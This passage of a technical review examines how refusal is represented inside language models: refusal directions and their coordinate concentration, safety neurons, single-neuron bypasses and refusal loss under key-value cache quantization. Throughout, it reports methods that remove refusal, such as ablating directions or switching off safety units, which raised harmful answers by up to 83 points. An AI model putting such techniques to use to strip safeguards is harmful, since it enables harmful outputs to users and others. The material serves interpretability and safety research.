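A 95% mask is a poor test for a few very large entries, because its size depends mostly on the thousands of ordinary ones. Gemma's figures show how much it could miss. The mask drops 49% of Gemma's coordinates. In a Gaussian vector, the smallest 49% would hold 6.7% of the squared length, but in Gemma they hold 5%. If a few outliers hold a share c and all the other entries are Gaussian, then

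(1 − c) · 6.7% = 5%

which gives c ≈ 25%. The same calculation with the 90% figure gives 22%. For Qwen, both figures give 14%, and for Phi and Mistral they give 6 to 7%, which is not far above what chance could produce.

These are estimates of how much the outliers could hold, since slightly heavier tails across all the entries would have a similar effect on the masks. But they are consistent with a single coordinate in Gemma holding almost a quarter of the squared length. The effective coordinate count of r would then be only about 19, compared with about 770 for a random direction in that model, even though the rest of the squared length would be spread as in a random direction.

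Even on this reading, the concentration claim fails in all four models, because most of the squared length does not lie on a few coordinates. A few entries are still larger than chance would produce. One could test whether they have a special effect by setting them to zero in r and removing the remaining direction from the model's activations. If Gemma's outlier accounts for 23% of the squared length, the remaining direction has a cosine of 0.88 with r, and removing it should still have most of the effect on refusal. Siu and colleagues do not report this experiment, and their controls change about half of the coordinates at once.

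### Why the two controls don't settle the matter

In the first control, Siu and colleagues multiplied r by a random rotation matrix Q but left the activations unrotated. They then kept only the largest entries of Qr, the same number as the original mask had kept. Over five rotations per model, the masked Qr had 0.6 to 11.2% of the effect of r. They conclude that the original mask works because refusal is aligned with the model's own coordinates.

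But Qr is almost perpendicular to r, as a randomly rotated vector usually is in a space with thousands of dimensions. The typical cosine between them is 1/√d, or 0.014 to 0.021 in these models. Removing Qr therefore leaves nearly all of r in place, with or without a mask. The control would fail just as badly if r were spread evenly over all the coordinates, so its failure is no evidence that r is concentrated in particular ones.

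Other data confirm that removing random directions has very little effect. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) removed five random directions, one at a time, from one layer of OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The model refused 62% of 100 harmful requests, and none of the removals changed any of its decisions. Removing the refusal direction from the same layer changed 50 of the 100 decisions, 33 of them from compliance to refusal. This shows that removing the refusal direction affects the model's decisions much more than removing a random one, although the intervention differed from the one in Siu and colleagues' study and did not suppress refusal.

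In the second control, Siu and colleagues removed r using only the coordinates that the mask drops. These are the smallest entries of r, 46 to 49% of the coordinates, and removing them produced 1 to 14% of the full effect. Because the dropped and kept sets have about the same number of coordinates, they take this as evidence that the large entries have a special function. But the large entries make up much more of r's magnitude.

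Along r, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts are ‖r‖ apart. If the masked intervention keeps a set of coordinates S, it reduces this gap to

‖r‖ − Σ_{i in S} rᵢ² / ‖r‖ = (1 − s)·‖r‖

where s is the share of squared length on S. The paper describes the mask in two ways. In the main text it applies to the activation before the position along r is computed, and in an appendix it applies to the vector that is subtracted. The formula is the same for both. The large entries close 95% of the gap and the small entries close 5%. The cosine between r and its small-entry version is √0.05, or 0.22. This control also had to fail, whether or not any coordinate is special.

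In both controls, Qwen and Mistral kept 11 to 14% of the full effect, while Gemma and Phi kept almost none. Siu and colleagues connect this difference to Qwen and Mistral storing refusal more redundantly. The 11 to 14% may just be the rate at which the unmodified models answer these prompts, since removing an unrelated direction should have no effect.

### A control that would decide

A better control would rotate the activations and the direction by the same matrix Q. For each activation v, it would compute Qv and Qr, keep the largest entries of Qr that hold 95% of its squared length, remove the masked component from Qv, and rotate the result back. Without a mask, this gives the original result because (Qv)·(Qr) = v·r, so any difference with a mask must come from using the new axes instead of the model's own.

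In the new axes, r looks like a random direction, so the mask would keep about 55% of the entries. It would still close 95% of the gap between the averages, so it should work about as well as the original mask. If it did, the original result would be no evidence about privileged coordinates. If it worked much worse, Siu and colleagues would be right that the model's own axes matter.

Smaller masks would better test whether refusal depends on a few coordinates. In Gemma, the ten largest entries of a rotated direction would hold about 4% of its squared length, while a single entry in the model's own axes may hold over 20%. If refusal does depend on a few coordinates, ten-entry masks would work far better in the model's own axes than in rotated ones.

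Such a rotation is technically harmless. When Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated all the matrices of a trained 200-million-parameter model in their study of privileged bases, its loss of about 3.02 barely changed. They also measured the kurtosis of its activations, a standard measure of heavy tails that equals 3 for a Gaussian vector. It was far above 3 in the model's own axes and almost exactly 3 after a rotation. For a vector whose entries average zero, kurtosis equals d/N, where N is the effective coordinate count. The kurtosis of r would therefore give its effective count without any intervention on the model, but Siu and colleagues do not report it.

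### Choosing coordinates by influence

Cheng and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, although they studied steering a model with a vector, not removing one. Deleting up to about 40% of the vector's entries at random only slightly weakened the steering effect. When they deleted the smallest entries first, most of the effect survived until about 80% were gone.

This result matches the Gaussian baseline, so it does not show that large entries matter beyond their share of the squared length. Deleting 40% of the entries at random leaves about 60% of the squared length, and deleting the smallest 80% of the entries in a Gaussian vector leaves about 65%. The effect therefore weakens at a similar remaining share in both cases, as it would if only the amount of squared length mattered. The match is rough, because Cheng and colleagues averaged over three kinds of steering vector, two of them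 trained, and nobody has checked that the entries of those two are Gaussian.

Their third method did find a few coordinates that matter much more than others. They estimated each coordinate's influence by how much a small change to it would affect how likely the model is to produce the steered next token rather than the unsteered one. In Llama 3.2 3B, they kept only the 9 most influential of the difference-in-means vector's 3,072 coordinates. The vector's success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts they had not used to choose the coordinates, fell by only about 5%.

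That would be hard to explain if the direction had no special coordinates. In a Gaussian vector with the same number of entries, the nine largest would hold about 3% of the squared length, and nine chosen by another criterion would hold less. The result suggests that later layers respond far more strongly to a few coordinates than to the rest. This is the best evidence that refusal can depend on a handful of coordinates, although it comes from one vector in one model. It does not support the concentration claim, which is about the vector's squared length.

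Cheng and colleagues also found that three ways of producing a steering vector lead to sets of influential coordinates that overlap more than chance would explain, at every threshold that removed entries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the selection depends on how the later layers respond, and those layers are the same for all three vectors. The paper does not report whether the influential coordinates are also outlier coordinates. If they were, that would strongly support the claim that the refusal direction overlaps with the outlier dimensions.

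### Which blocks write the direction

Siu and colleagues' other main finding does not depend on the choice of axes. The residual stream is a sum, so r is also a sum of contributions from the attention and MLP blocks before the chosen layer. They asked how many of these blocks they needed to change to reproduce the effect of removing r from the whole stream.

The search started with all 27 to 39 components (the blocks plus the initial token embedding) and repeatedly dropped the one that contributed least, judged first by the model's average position along r and then by its answers. This left 10 to 13 components per model, 28 to 48% of the total. Removing r from the outputs of these components alone reproduced 88 to 101% of the effect.

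The omitted components had almost no effect in Gemma (1.6%) and Phi (3.3%). Their effect was larger in Mistral (18%) and Qwen (35%), so other blocks in those models can partly produce the same effect as the selected ones. The exact selection is also somewhat arbitrary, because more than half of the elimination steps had near-ties. Breaking these ties at random changed some of the selected components, although 8 to 12 appeared in every run. The selected blocks supply only 50 to 63% of r, and the rest comes from many small contributions.

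Attention blocks make the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction r. Several of them write in the direction of r on harmful prompts, but orthogonal or opposite to it on harmless ones. Most MLP blocks write in the direction of r on both kinds of prompt, which suggests that attention does more to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Restricting the intervention to these blocks also did less damage to Phi's general abilities. Removing r from all earlier blocks lowered Phi's accuracy by 22 points on MMLU and by 28 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With only the selected blocks and the 95% mask, both losses were below 2 points. In the other three models, neither version lowered accuracy by more than 3 points. The Phi result shows that a direction can affect refusal and general ability through different blocks, so losing both after a crude intervention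 does not mean that they depend on the same computation.

In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head contributes specifically to the refusal direction. The strongest head supplied 12% of the total and the top ten supplied 45%, but it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP blocks supplied another 38% of what the model writes along the direction. One attention block contains dozens of heads, so a limited set of blocks may write refusal even though many units inside them contribute.

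Siu and colleagues also compared the coordinates on which different blocks write. Each block's large values are at different coordinates from those of other blocks, and they do not line up with the largest entries of r. Siu and colleagues describe the unevenness of r as emerging when these separate patterns add up. A simpler account is that the sum of a dozen unrelated uneven lists tends to be Gaussian, which is roughly what they found. If refusal had a small set of reserved coordinates, we would expect several blocks to write on the same ones.

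### Outlier coordinates in the request and at the decision token

Testing the overlap claim also requires knowing which coordinates have extreme activations, and at which tokens. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured each coordinate's share of the total variance in several open models. At content tokens, the tokens of the request itself, coordinate 458 held 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5 7B and coordinate 788 held 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. If the variance were spread equally, each coordinate in these two models would hold less than 0.03%. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, one coordinate held 70%.

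The same coordinates tend to stay extreme within a model family. Sun and colleagues (2024) found massive activations at coordinate 2070 in both Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which suggests that one model was trained from the other. OLMo-3 is an exception to the pattern of strong outliers, with only 1.4% of the variance in its top coordinate. The model normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and a similar design greatly reduced extreme values in training runs by Sun and colleagues (2026).

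If refusal used coordinate 458 or 788, we would expect that coordinate to stand out at the decision token, where researchers usually measure r. Reblitz-Richardson reports that no small group of coordinates dominates at this token in OLMo-3 or Llama. In OLMo-3, the largest coordinate held 0.2% of the variance at this token. The evidence for Llama is indirect. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation changed the geometry little at this token, and it should have changed it a great deal if a few coordinates dominated.

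The table gives the effective dimension of the activations at the two kinds of token. Reblitz-Richardson computed these figures from 240 texts per model, or 128 for GPT-OSS. The variance shares come from other samples.

| Model | Largest variance share of one coordinate, content tokens | Effective dimension, content tokens (last token / average of all) | Effective dimension, decision token |
|---|---|---|---|
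| OLMo-3 7B | 1.4% | 62.8 / 40.4 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 42.4 / 32.7 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 97.3 / 26.7 | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 70% | not reported | 9.4 |

After standardizing the coordinates, the GPT-OSS figure is 12.8, so the paper describes the decision token as having roughly 9 to 15 effective dimensions.

The table also shows that "content tokens" is too broad a category. If one coordinate holds a share c of the variance, the effective dimension can be at most 1/c². For Qwen's 59%, that limit is 2.9, but the effective dimension at content tokens is over 30, so the two figures must describe different activations. In the sample that gave 59%, Qwen's effective dimension was 1.0 and Llama's was 1.5. Coordinate 458 therefore dominates only some samples of request text, probably because only some include the first token, where most massive activations occur.

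### Few directions, many coordinates

Effective dimension counts the directions along which activations vary, and each direction can combine many coordinates. An effective dimension of 9 to 15 therefore doesn't imply that the decision token uses only 9 to 15 coordinates, or that refusal must lie on some of them. In OLMo-3, the activations at the decision token vary along about 15 directions, but no coordinate holds more than 0.2% of the variance, so at least 500 coordinates must contribute. The effective dimension is low because those coordinates vary together.

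Reblitz-Richardson tested more directly whether the low effective dimension came from a few dominant coordinates, by shuffling each coordinate's values among the texts. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates, so the effective dimension would have stayed low if a few dominant coordinates were the cause. It rose instead. The original figures were 4 to 8% of the shuffled ones, so the shuffled effective dimension was above 200 in three models and about 110 in GPT-OSS.

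The 1/c² limit then means that no coordinate can hold more than about 7% of the variance at the decision token in OLMo-3, Qwen or Llama, or more than about 9% in GPT-OSS. The paper does not draw this conclusion, which extends the finding of a clean decision token to Qwen and GPT-OSS, the models with the strongest outliers elsewhere.

Even where outliers dominate, the leading direction is spread over more than one coordinate. In the sample where Llama's effective dimension was 1.5, the leading direction must have held at least two thirds of the variance. Coordinate 788 held 32% of the variance, so more than half of that direction's squared length was on other coordinates. This fits how massive activations arise, since a single trigger sets several coordinates in fixed proportions.

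### How far this counts against overlap

These measurements make it less likely that the refusal direction at the decision token lies mainly on outlier coordinates. If r had most of its squared length on one coordinate, harmful and harmless prompts would differ strongly there, so its variance would be high in a sample containing both. But a coordinate with 7% of the variance would still be far above average and could account for a noticeable part of r, so the limit is compatible with something like Gemma's outlying entry.

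Variance also misses constant extreme values, which the model could still need, so the dependence claim remains open.

The refusal direction also doesn't always work best at the decision token. The vector that Cheng and colleagues could reduce to nine coordinates came from the fourth-last token of Llama 3.2's template, and their best vector for Qwen3 8B came from the eighth-last. Arditi and colleagues chose earlier template tokens for 4 of their 13 models. Reblitz-Richardson's results for the decision token don't show whether these earlier tokens are also clean.

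Reblitz-Richardson also found evidence against overlap by comparing the variance along the refusal direction with the variance along random directions. These were drawn to follow the same overall pattern of variation as the activations, so they lean towards high-variance coordinates. In OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS, the variance along the refusal direction ranked in the lowest tenth, so the refusal direction seems to put little weight on those coordinates. The OLMo-3 result is weak evidence, because that model has no strong outliers. The GPT-OSS result is more informative, but the paper also describes the difference between refusing and complying as the main axis of variation at GPT-OSS's decision token. The two statements are compatible only if they refer to different samples of activations.

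These results on position all come from one research programme that studied four models. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the programme examined the outlier's position mainly in Llama, with OLMo-3 as a check, and that nobody outside it has replicated the work. Neither Reblitz-Richardson nor Siu and colleagues compare the largest entries of r with the same model's outlier coordinates, and they studied no model in common. We therefore can't tell whether Gemma's one outlying entry or Qwen3's eight fall on coordinates where the activations are also extreme.

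## Experiments that change single units or directions inside the model

The entries of r show where harmful and harmless prompts differ, but a model may not use every difference. To find out what refusal depends on, researchers change part of a model's activations and check whether its answers change. They have changed single coordinates of the residual stream, MLP neurons and whole directions. Most of the experiments change neurons or directions, and these reveal less about coordinates than one might expect.

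### Sufficiency, necessity and specificity

A part of a model is sufficient for refusal if activating it makes the model refuse harmless requests. It is necessary if removing it makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. It is specific to refusal if changing it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

If either of two neurons can trigger refusal alone, each is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other can still trigger refusal when one is removed. A coordinate can also be necessary for refusal without being specific to it, if all of the model's behaviour depends on that coordinate. For example, setting Llama 2 7B's massive activations to zero would stop the model from refusing, but only because it could no longer predict text at all.

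Scoring can hide a model's collapse into gibberish. A test that checks for refusal phrases like "I'm sorry" counts gibberish as compliance, while a test that checks for harmful content counts the same output as safe.

Setting a neuron to zero can also do damage unrelated to the information it carries, as with massive activations. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing a neuron's value with an average. In all ten models tested, this changed the length of the activation vector by less than 0.5% on average. The study counts a neuron as a safety neuron only if replacing its value lowers the probability of refusal by more than the same change to 300 control neurons would explain.

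### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the MLP neurons that safety training changes most. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, and then to avoid harmful answers. The second step only rescaled the activations in the MLP blocks, so each neuron kept its meaning. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed. They then copied the top neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the earlier version as it generated answers.

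About 20,000 neurons, or 3 to 6% of the total, made the earlier version almost as safe as the safety-trained one. They closed 81 to 102% of the gap between the two versions' harmfulness scores on the main test set, and 71 to 82% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had no effect. Perplexity rose by at most 0.1.

This is good evidence of sufficiency, but the experiment could not have found safety in attention blocks, because the safety training left them unchanged. The neurons are also not specific to safety. Chen and colleagues found many of the same ones, with different activation patterns, when they searched for neurons that matter for helpfulness.

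Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also searched attention blocks and found most of their safety neurons there, 77% in Llama 2 7B. They use "neuron" more broadly, for any row or column of a weight matrix. They measured how much removing each unit changed a layer's output, and kept the units that had a large effect on every request in a set of harmful requests. The table shows the results of switching off about 0.5% of all units. Harmful answers are averaged over three test sets, and ability is the average score on MMLU and GSM8K.

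| Model | Harmful answers: unmodified / random units off / safety units off | Ability: unmodified / random units off / safety units off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2% / 6.0% / 87.2% | 36.5 / 35.6 / 34.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0% / 21.9% / 82.8% | 70.6 / 68.4 / 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.7% / 38.6% / 86.5% | 51.4 / 51.5 / 50.3 |

Turning off the safety units raised the share of harmful answers by 50 to 83 percentage points and reduced ability by only about one point more than turning off random units did. The safety units are therefore necessary for most refusals in these models, and fairly specific to safety. However, Zhao and colleagues classified answers by keywords, which can't reliably distinguish help from a warning.

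Training only these units on 50 examples of refusal reduced the share of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B from 65.5% to 2.0% across four kinds of attack, with no loss of ability. So a model can learn to refuse more reliably through these units alone. But the comparison was with a different defence, not with training the same number of random units, which might have worked as well.

The safety units also depend on the language of the request. The sets of safety units for any two of five languages typically overlapped by less than 30%. *Who Transfers Safety?* identifies a small set of neurons shared between languages, and suppressing these neurons lowers safety in several languages. The findings are compatible, since a small overlap can still be important for safety.

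### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) show how much results depend on what counts as a refusal. They measured the gap between a model's scores for refusing first words, such as "Sorry", and compliant ones, such as "Sure". They then ranked the 350,208 MLP neurons of Qwen3 4B by how strongly each neuron's output favours the refusing words, multiplied by how much its activation changes when the prompt is altered.

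Removing the top 50 neurons, all in the last fifth of the layers, reduced the gap by 64%, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. When Liu and colleagues copied the top 50 neurons' values from harmful prompts into six harmless ones, the model refused all six. These neurons are therefore sufficient, and largely necessary, for a refusing first word.

Removing these neurons affects the form of the model's answer much more than whether it helps. On 520 harmful requests, removing them changed the form of the answer in 80% of cases. In 57% of cases, the usual refusal became a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. The model complied only three times, each time with a disclaimer. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control the refusal template, not whether the model refuses. In a smaller test in the same paper, however, the same removal turned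 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test used only the first 60 tokens of each answer, so some of those 12 may have been warnings.

Even the template does not depend on one fixed set of neurons. For prompts about suicide, the same method found a set that overlapped by 66% with the general set but lacked the general set's most important neuron. Removing the general set made the model refuse 7 of 17 suicide prompts that it had answered ambiguously. The effect of removing neurons also varies between models. Removing 50 neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B but had no effect in Gemma 2 9B.

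The counts of 20,000 and 50 differ so much mainly because one study scored the harmfulness of whole answers and the other scored the choice of first word. The locations also differ. Switching off Zhao and colleagues' units in just the first 10 to 16 layers disabled nearly all refusal, while the 50 neurons are near the output. Perhaps early units help detect a harmful request and late ones affect the wording of the reply.

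Liu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why some studies locate safety behaviour in attention and others in MLP neurons. They compared the weights of Qwen2.5 7B before and after chat training. All the changes above their detection threshold were in attention blocks, and none were in the 50 neurons they had identified. Training may have changed attention so that it sends a signal to existing neurons.

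### From one neuron to one coordinate

Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found that in each of seven models, one MLP neuron can control whether the model refuses. The best single residual-stream coordinate has a much smaller effect in the two models for which they describe results.

The neuron result does not support the concentration claim, because one neuron can write to every coordinate. A neuron with activation a adds the vector

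a·w

to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of W_down and has one entry per coordinate. If a single neuron wrote the whole refusal direction, r would be a multiple of w, and the two vectors would have the same effective coordinate count. With d = 4,096 and Gaussian entries, that count would be about 1,365.

The count could also be very low. The neuron that Mao and colleagues linked to massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B has a column with most of its length on a few coordinates. Computing the effective count of w for the known refusal neurons would show which case applies, without intervening on the model.

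The coordinate result is more informative. If one coordinate held most of r's squared length, changing it should have about as much effect as changing r itself. The best coordinate's weak effect is evidence against this most extreme form of the concentration claim, at least in those two models. Several coordinates could still matter together, like the nine that preserved most of a steering vector's effect in Llama 3.2 3B. Interpreting the best coordinate's weak effect would also require knowing the effect of an equal change to a random coordinate, and whether the best coordinate is an outlier.

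### Several directions for refusal

Refusal may also have more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusal directions for 11 categories, including harmful requests, requests the model is unable to fulfil and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions is typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are close to perpendicular. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of one vector's squared length lies along the other, so the largest entries of one refusal direction may be small in another.

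Adding any of the 11 directions to the activations made the models refuse more, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Each direction is therefore sufficient to induce refusal. But at the strengths reported, the models usually refused over 90% of benign requests too, so the effect was not selective.

Removing a single category's direction usually reversed far fewer refusals than removing a direction computed from all the categories together. The study tested 11 single-category directions in three models, and in 30 of these 33 cases the removal reversed fewer than 40% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts. Removing the combined direction reversed 70 to 87%. The study's explanation is that the categories share a core of features but also involve others specific to particular topics or styles. It identified these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately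 trained network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* instead finds directions by optimization, searching for vectors that control refusal but leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. A cone in this study consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + … + λₖbₖ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one λ > 0

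where the b's are perpendicular directions. Every vector in the cone affects refusal. The study also shows that perpendicular directions need not be independent, because removing one can change what later layers write along another. It does find some directions that remain independent under this stricter test.

The optimized directions are also more specific to refusal. In seven models, removing the usual difference-in-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by 5.6 points on average. Removing an optimized direction lowered them by 3.1 points. The difference-in-means direction thus seems to include something that isn't needed for refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports a similar effect in four reasoning models, where removing a refusal direction generally lowered scores on three reasoning benchmarks. That direction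 was computed while the model was reasoning, and it had little in common with the one at the end of the prompt.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what further safety training adds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) and fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it. One dominant direction explained most of the change and predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a mention of ChatGPT. Removing one of these smaller directions eliminated the learned refusal of one type of jailbreak but not of the others. They measured only what the additional training changed, so their method would miss anything the original chat model already used to refuse plainly harmful requests.

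Model size may also matter. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that one direction is enough to account for refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. Arditi and colleagues found one direction enough in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the difference may come from the newer model family or from the method of computing the direction. The Qwen3 result is consistent with the finding that a single neuron can gate refusal in large models, because one strong influence can outweigh several others.

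These results weaken the claim that refusal is a single direction, but they leave the concentration claim open, because the angles between directions don't depend on the coordinate axes. A five-dimensional cone could lie along five coordinate axes, so that every direction in it has an effective count of at most 5, or each of its directions could involve more than a thousand coordinates. The results do show that measuring one vector r is not enough. A test of concentration should compute the effective count for each category's direction and for several directions within a cone.

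### Varied refusals and the rank of the refusal representation

The number of refusal directions may partly reflect how repetitive the training data are. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. For each harmful prompt i, let xᵢ be its activation minus the average activation on harmless prompts. The stable rank of these vectors is

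Σ‖xᵢ‖² / max over directions v of Σ(xᵢ·v)²

This is the total squared length of the vectors, divided by the most of it that any single direction can capture. It equals 1 if the vectors all lie on one line, and k if they are spread equally over k perpendicular directions. In the unmodified model it was between about 1 and 3.

Labunets traces this to the first word of the refusals used in training. Training on a refusal pushes the last layer's activation towards the vector the model uses to score that word. If every refusal starts with "I'm sorry", the push is nearly the same for all harmful prompts. For the training targets alone, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common first word. It is 1 when all refusals start with the same word, and 16 when 16 first words are equally common.

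Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions, with refusals that began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words, and measured each copy when it first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied first words led to a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then suppressed refusal less. Because every copy had the same questions, differences in topic can't explain the result. An earlier test in the unmodified model gave a similar pattern, but the harmful prompts also varied in that test.

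The dominance of one direction may therefore be partly a product of uniform training data rather than a general fact about how models represent refusal. The evidence comes from a single model with a billion parameters, and the controlled test used refusals of harmless questions. The stable rank also depends on the length of r. Each xᵢ is r plus that prompt's deviation from the harmful average, so the stable rank is close to 1 whenever the deviations are small compared with r. A higher stable rank could mean that refusal uses more directions, or that the shared shift r is weaker.

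Stable rank also counts directions, so varied refusals might raise it without changing how many coordinates each direction uses. Computing the effective coordinate count of r in the five trained copies would show whether training data affect that count as well as stable rank.

### Sycophancy and the experiments still missing

The best unit-level evidence on a behaviour other than refusal concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 2B factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model gave in on 11 of 30 questions before they removed 20 neurons and on none afterwards.

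But removing ten of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting false claims in a user's first message. Its correction rate on 200 such prompts fell from 51.5% to zero. Doubling the ten neurons' output raised the rate from 52% to 88%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever came before, which helps when the user's message contains an error but does harm when the model's own answer was right. Testing only for sycophancy would have made the neurons look like a specific cause of it.

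The effect was weaker in a larger model, Qwen3 4B, where removing 50 neurons reduced the rate of giving in from 60% to 16.7%. As with refusal, these results don't show which residual-stream coordinates the neurons use. They also can't show whether honesty or harmful personas depend on a few coordinates.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether removing outlier coordinates weakens refusal more than other damage that reduces general ability equally, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. Researchers could shrink a model's outlier coordinates step by step until its MMLU score fell by, say, five points, disturb ordinary coordinates in a second copy until its score fell by the same amount, and then compare refusal in the two. Replacing outlier values with their averages, as Sun and colleagues (2024) did with massive activations, would be a useful third condition. The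 scoring would have to distinguish refusals, warnings, harmful answers and gibberish.

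## Key-value cache quantization and refusal

Compression can only partly replace the missing experiment, because outliers make rounding coarser, which could damage refusal even if refusal depends on ordinary values. The most detailed study of this effect is on the key-value cache.

### What the cache stores

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, and for each new token its attention heads need the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change, so serving software computes them once and stores them in memory, in the key-value cache. The cache grows with every token. *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* (Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues) reports that in conventional models it often takes up most of the GPU memory at 128,000 tokens or more. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the cache without changing the model's weights.

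A channel is one entry of a key or value vector. Some key channels have far larger values than the others, much like the outlier features of the residual stream.

### How a large channel can erase a small one

Uniform quantization replaces each number with the nearest of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, where b is the number of bits:

step = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

n = round(x / step) + z

restored x = (n − z) · step

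The cache stores only the whole number n, which runs from 0 to 2ᵇ − 1. The offset z is the value of n that represents zero.

Suppose b = 4, which gives 16 levels. An outlier channel runs from −32 to 32, and a channel that matters for refusal runs from −1 to 1. If both share one scale, the step is 64/15, or about 4.3, and values between about −2.1 and 2.1 round to zero. That range includes every value in the refusal channel, so all its information is lost. If the refusal channel has its own scale, the step is 2/15, or about 0.13, and a value of 0.7 is recovered as 0.67.

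The damage an outlier does therefore depends on how many channels share its scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for all the keys in a layer, and the widely used serving program vLLM supports it, according to its documentation, *Quantized KV Cache*. Per-token quantization uses one scale for each token, so the token's large and small channels still share a scale. Per-group quantization uses one scale for each block of neighbouring channels, for example 64. Per-channel quantization gives every channel its own scale and, as *PatternKV* (2025) notes, confines an outlier's error to its own channel. It is already established for keys, though its benefit shrinks under extreme compression, as Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OScaR*.

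### Refusal under a compressed cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their 1,894 prompts include the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, two smaller sets of harmful prompts, 450 questions that test for excessive refusal, and 541 instructions with checkable formatting requirements. They quantized each key and value and immediately dequantized it, using one scale per token. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or as compliance, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of 200 replies.

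Their main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = (requests refused at 16 bits but answered at b bits) / (requests refused at 16 bits)

Models differed greatly in how much compression they tolerated. Qwen2.5 7B broke down at 6 bits, while Gemma 2 9B kept nearly all its refusals at 3 bits but lost 92% of them at 2 bits. The table gives six cases from AdvBench, with perplexity measured on Wikipedia text.

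| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, 16-bit → compressed | Refusal rate, 16-bit → compressed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 63.1% → 61.9% | 15.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B, 3 bits | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B, 3 bits | 6.86 → 62.1 | 93.8% → 47.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 3 bits | 7.73 → 11.7 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3 bits | 6.43 → 31.0 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 1.7% |
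| Qwen2.5 7B, 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 99.0% → 10.0% | 90.3% |

Xu and colleagues emphasize Mistral 7B, which lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose to only 1.03 times the baseline. An operator who monitored only perplexity would have missed the drop in refusals.

Xu and colleagues also tested a real server, running Qwen2.5 7B in vLLM with the cache in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. With the e5m2 variant of FP8, 30 of 99 refusals flipped. With e4m3, which is more precise, 7 flipped (about 7%), a much higher rate than the 0.2% they found with simulated 8-bit rounding. vLLM quantizes the cache only if the operator sets an option, although Xu and colleagues call cache quantization a production default in another version of the paper.

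The FP8 result probably has a different cause from the example above. Floating-point levels lie closer together near zero, so rounding changes a number by at most about a sixteenth of its size in e4m3 and an eighth in e5m2. A small channel keeps this relative precision even next to an outlier, and the largest absolute errors are in the outlier itself. The lost refusals therefore suggest that Qwen's refusals also depend on accurate values in its large channels, though the rest of its behaviour may too. The effect may also be uncommon. Kadadekar (2026), in *Technical Report 145*, reports a null result for the e4m3 cache in vLLM across 24,054 test records from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, one of them a smaller Qwen2.5.

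### Whether refusal suffers more than other abilities

The claim that refusal depends on a few outlier dimensions holds only if compression reduces refusal more than the model's other abilities. Mistral 7B's overall refusal rate hardly changed, though the model looks like the best example of such a drop. It refused 328 of the 520 requests before compression and 322 after. Since 50 refusals became answers, about 44 answers must have become refusals. At 3 bits, 56 refusals became answers, but the model refused 330 requests in total, two more than before compression.

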